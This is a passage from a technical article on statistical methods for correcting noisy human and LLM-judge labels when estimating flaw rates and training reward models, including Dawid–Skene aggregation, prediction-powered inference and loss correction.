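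For human labelers the assumption is often false, because people's criteria shift with the base rate. Suppose A has a neutral criterion on a gold set where half the items are flawed, but uses B's strict criterion on ordinary outputs, of which 10% are flawed. A then flags 6.8% of the ordinary outputs, and the correction gives an estimated flaw rate of −14%. This error is obvious because a rate can't be negative. An error that gives a believable rate is more dangerous. Suppose A keeps the neutral criterion, but a new model has subtler flaws and A catches only half of them. A flags 19.4% of the new model's outputs, and the correction, still using the old error rates, gives 5%, which is half the true rate.

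Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which correcting the grades made a comparison less accurate. Two AI judges graded answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw grades put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points with one judge's grades and 22 with the other's. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − FA) was .09 for Gemma and .38 for Qwen. Since the estimator divides by H − FA, a small value magnifies errors. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting intervals were about 100 points wide.

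Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the flagged rate and subtracts the excess of flags over true flaws in a gold set. A tuned version gives the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the untuned method already has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give these results for labeler A with 1,000 random gold items, unlimited ordinary labels and a true flaw rate of 10%:

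| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 10% ± 1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% ± 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 2.3 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 1.6 points |

Unlimited labels from A therefore improve the estimate only slightly over the gold labels alone, and only with tuning. The gold items must also be a random sample of the outputs. If half of the gold items were flawed, A would flag exactly half of them, so there would be no excess for the untuned method to subtract and its estimate would be the raw 22.8%.

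### Estimating error rates without gold items

If several people label each output, their pattern of agreement can reveal their error rates even when nobody knows the true labels. Dawid and Skene introduced the standard method in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers that conflicted. It starts with a guess about which outputs are flawed, usually the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

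1. Treat the current guesses as true and calculate the base rate and each labeler's hit and false-alarm rates.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is flawed.

In the second step, the odds that an output is flawed start at p/(1 − p). Each flag multiplies them by that labeler's H/FA, and each pass multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − FA). A flag from A multiplies the odds by about 5 and a flag from B by 25, because B rarely flags sound outputs. Each output now has a probability of being flawed instead of a firm label, and the next round uses that probability to weight the output.

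Suppose two labelers like A and one like B judge a very large number of outputs, and their errors are independent:

| | Share flawed | A's H and FA | B's H and FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.2% | .92, .14 | .48, .02 |
| After one round | 10.2% | .88, .15 | .48, .02 |
| True values | 10% | .84, .16 | .50, .02 |

Further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true values. The method needs at least three labelers. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each labeler). Two labelers give only three numbers for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to only two AI classifiers, so it also relied on starting values from 400 gold labels and a prior assumption that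 the classifiers were fairly accurate.

The estimated rates convert into d′ and c for each labeler, so the method already fits a simple signal detection model. A shortcut described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) gives each labeler a single error rate for both kinds of output, which forces c to be 0 and would misrepresent B. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) extends the model by letting items differ in difficulty. It also rules out labelers who are worse than chance, because otherwise the model would fit the data equally well with every label reversed.

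### When labelers make the same mistakes

The method assumes that labelers err independently and that a labeler's answer depends on the output "only through its label" (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). A shared blind spot breaks both assumptions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and 40 of those look sound to every labeler. Labelers like A flag 84% of the other 60 flawed outputs and 16% of everything else. The method will estimate that 6% of outputs are flawed and that each labeler catches 84% of flaws, when the true figures are 10% and 57%. These estimates fit the labels perfectly, so more labeling by the same people would not reveal the error.

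Tests with AI judges show how much shared errors can matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

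k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation between the judges' errors was .39, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse, at 70.7%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, which may account for some of the apparent errors, but the correlation remained high on sentences where people mostly agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide as much information as four to six independent votes, so human labelers share fewer errors than these models but are still far from independent.

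Some newer methods model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly they vote together, and lets this term differ between the two true classes. Compared with a weighted vote that assumed independence, this raised the accuracy of six AI judges' combined labels from 82% to 90% at recognizing passages that answer a question, from 72% to 79% at recognizing toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at telling correct summaries from false ones.

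The improvement is possible because agreement among judges can be evidence. If judges tend to vote the same way on toxic comments, sometimes for the wrong answer, a unanimous vote either way is some evidence that a comment is toxic. The example of the 40 hidden flaws has no such pattern, because labelers treat those outputs exactly as they treat sound ones.

### Correcting the training loss

A reward model learns by minimizing a loss, a number that is high when its predictions disagree with the labels. In 2013 Natarajan and colleagues showed how to change the loss so that, on average, training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on true ones. Let L(flawed) be the loss if the output is really flawed and L(sound) the loss if it is really sound. The corrected losses are

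for a flag: [(1 − FA) × L(flawed) − (1 − H) × L(sound)]/(H − FA)

for a pass: [H × L(sound) − FA × L(flawed)]/(H − FA)

For labeler A, a flag counts as 1.24 × L(flawed) − 0.24 × L(sound), where the negative term allows for the chance that the flag is wrong. For a weak labeler with a d′ of 0.5 and a neutral criterion, the weights are about 3 and −2. These weights still give the right loss on average, but each label moves the model further, often in the wrong direction, so training needs far more labels.

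When error rates are the same for every output, a reward model already ranks outputs correctly without this correction. The correction only restores the scale, which a simpler calculation could do after training. For example, if the model predicts that labelers like A would approve an output 70.4% of the time, the output's chance of a flaw is (.84 − .704)/.68, or 20%. The corrected loss is more useful when labelers differ. If A judged all the code and B all the essays, an ordinary reward model would score essays too high relative to code because B is reluctant to flag flaws. Separate corrections for A and B would remove this bias.

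The same idea works for comparisons. If labelers pick the wrong output in a fixed share ε of pairs, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × L(their choice) − ε × L(the other choice)]/(1 − 2ε)

In 2024 Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied this correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for mistakes between outputs of similar quality, so ε should cover only slips that are equally likely however obvious the better output is, such as pressing the wrong button. It should not cover errors that come from favoring confident answers.

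In the earlier example of two styles, 20% of plain answers and 40% of confident ones were flawed, and labelers judged plain answers as A does and confident ones as B does. If the two styles are equally common, the overall hit rate is .61 and the false-alarm rate is .10. Correcting the labels with these averages gives estimates that 38% of plain answers and 22% of confident ones are flawed. The overall estimate of 30% is correct, but plain answers wrongly appear to be flawed more often than confident ones. With separate hit and false-alarm rates for each style, the same formula recovers the correct 20% and 40%, but someone first has to suspect that style matters and collect gold items for both styles.

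Difficulty causes a similar problem, which Pan and colleagues argue is typical of preference data because labelers disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Their training method doesn't need error rates. It matches each labeled output to the reward model's predictions for similar outputs, with a penalty that rises with the difference in meaning and in score, and leaves the share with the highest penalties unmatched. The method assumes that a wrong label will clash with the scores of similar outputs. This is probably true of careless clicks, but not of errors caused by consistent leniency toward confident answers.

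### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference can also guide training. A model learns in small steps, each in the direction of a gradient, which is the change in its parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, calculate three gradients at each step:

- T, from the trusted labels on a small set of n examples
- C, from cheap labels on the same examples
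- U, from cheap labels on a much larger set

The model then follows the combination

a × T + b × U + (1 − a − b) × C

If a is 1, the step becomes T + b × (U − C). The cheap labels' bias cancels in the difference, so the step is right on average, but it is noisy because T rests on few examples. If a is 0 and b is 1, the model learns only from the larger set of cheap labels and takes on all their bias. In general, a share 1 − a of the bias remains. When cheap labels are plentiful, the total error is smallest at

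a = B²/(B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias and S is the part of the trusted gradient's variance that the cheap labels can't predict. If B² equals S/50, then a should be 0.5 with 50 trusted examples and 0.91 with 500. The method estimates good values of a and b during training.

Most of the experiments created cheap labels by flipping correct ones at random, which is the easy kind of error. One used small reward models instead, whose disagreements with people concerned matters of style such as length and formatting. Five percent of the labels were trusted, and the table shows how often the resulting reward model agreed with the preferred answer in new pairs:

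| Source of cheap labels | Its agreement with people | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction (a = 1) | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels without correction made results worse once the cheap labels were poor enough. ABC-Align was the most accurate throughout, and it also performed best in tests with DPO and with reinforcement learning on math problems. In the DPO test, it reached 72% with 5% trusted labels, while training only on trusted labels reached 68% with 30%.

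The size of the advantage is uncertain. Cheap labels that agree with people half the time carry no information about which answer is better, yet they appear to add five points. By Frankel and colleagues' theory, the method should fall back on the unbiased correction when the cheap labels are very bad, but that correction gained nothing here. Their results are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy was 77% with 1% trusted labels and 20% of the cheap labels flipped, but about 68% in a separate test that should have been easier, with 5% trusted labels and 10% of the cheap ones flipped.

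A developer worried about a particular bias may also want less of it than this method leaves. The method accepts some bias in return for less noise, which is sensible if the aim is accuracy on new pairs. But optimization can amplify a mild preference, so a small leftover bonus for confidence may do more damage than the noise would have. The experiments measured only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the preference for long or heavily formatted answers had gone. If the people who provide the trusted labels share the other labelers' bias, the method can't correct it.

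### Choosing a correction

If the only problem is that labelers are too strict with every output, almost any of these methods works. One gold set gives the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA), which the estimator uses to correct the flaw rate. The reward model's ranking needs no correction. Recalibrating probabilities or learning rating thresholds would also work.

If labelers are too strict only about confident answers, the developer needs separate error rates for that style, or trusted labels that cover it well. If confident wording instead makes flaws hard to see, the same formulas still apply but achieve much less. The table assumes that 40% of confident answers are flawed and that the developer has unlimited ordinary labels:

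| Problem with confident answers | H | FA | Gold items needed to estimate the flaw rate within 5 points | Chance of a flaw if flagged | Chance of a flaw if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict criterion | .50 | .02 | 750 | 94% | 25% |
| Low sensitivity | .30 | .16 | 12,900 | 56% | 36% |
| No visible evidence | .16 | .16 | No number is enough | 40% | 40% |

In the second case, the correction is a poor use of gold items, because experts could estimate the rate equally well on their own by labeling about 370 random confident answers. Even a perfect estimate of the rate wouldn't show which passed answers are flawed.

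Labelers who used a strict criterion noticed more flaws than they reported. If they also rated their confidence that an output was flawed, the developer can later lower the confidence needed to count it as flawed and turn many misses into hits. Yes-or-no labels don't record that confidence, which is a good reason to collect ratings from the start.

In the last row, labelers never had the evidence, so they are as likely to flag a sound answer as a flawed one. H − FA is then zero, and the formulas divide by zero. Any correction of the labels is calculated from what labelers reported, so it can't separate flawed answers from sound ones if the reports follow the same pattern for both. As with the clinical note that leaves out an allergy, someone has to check information outside the output.
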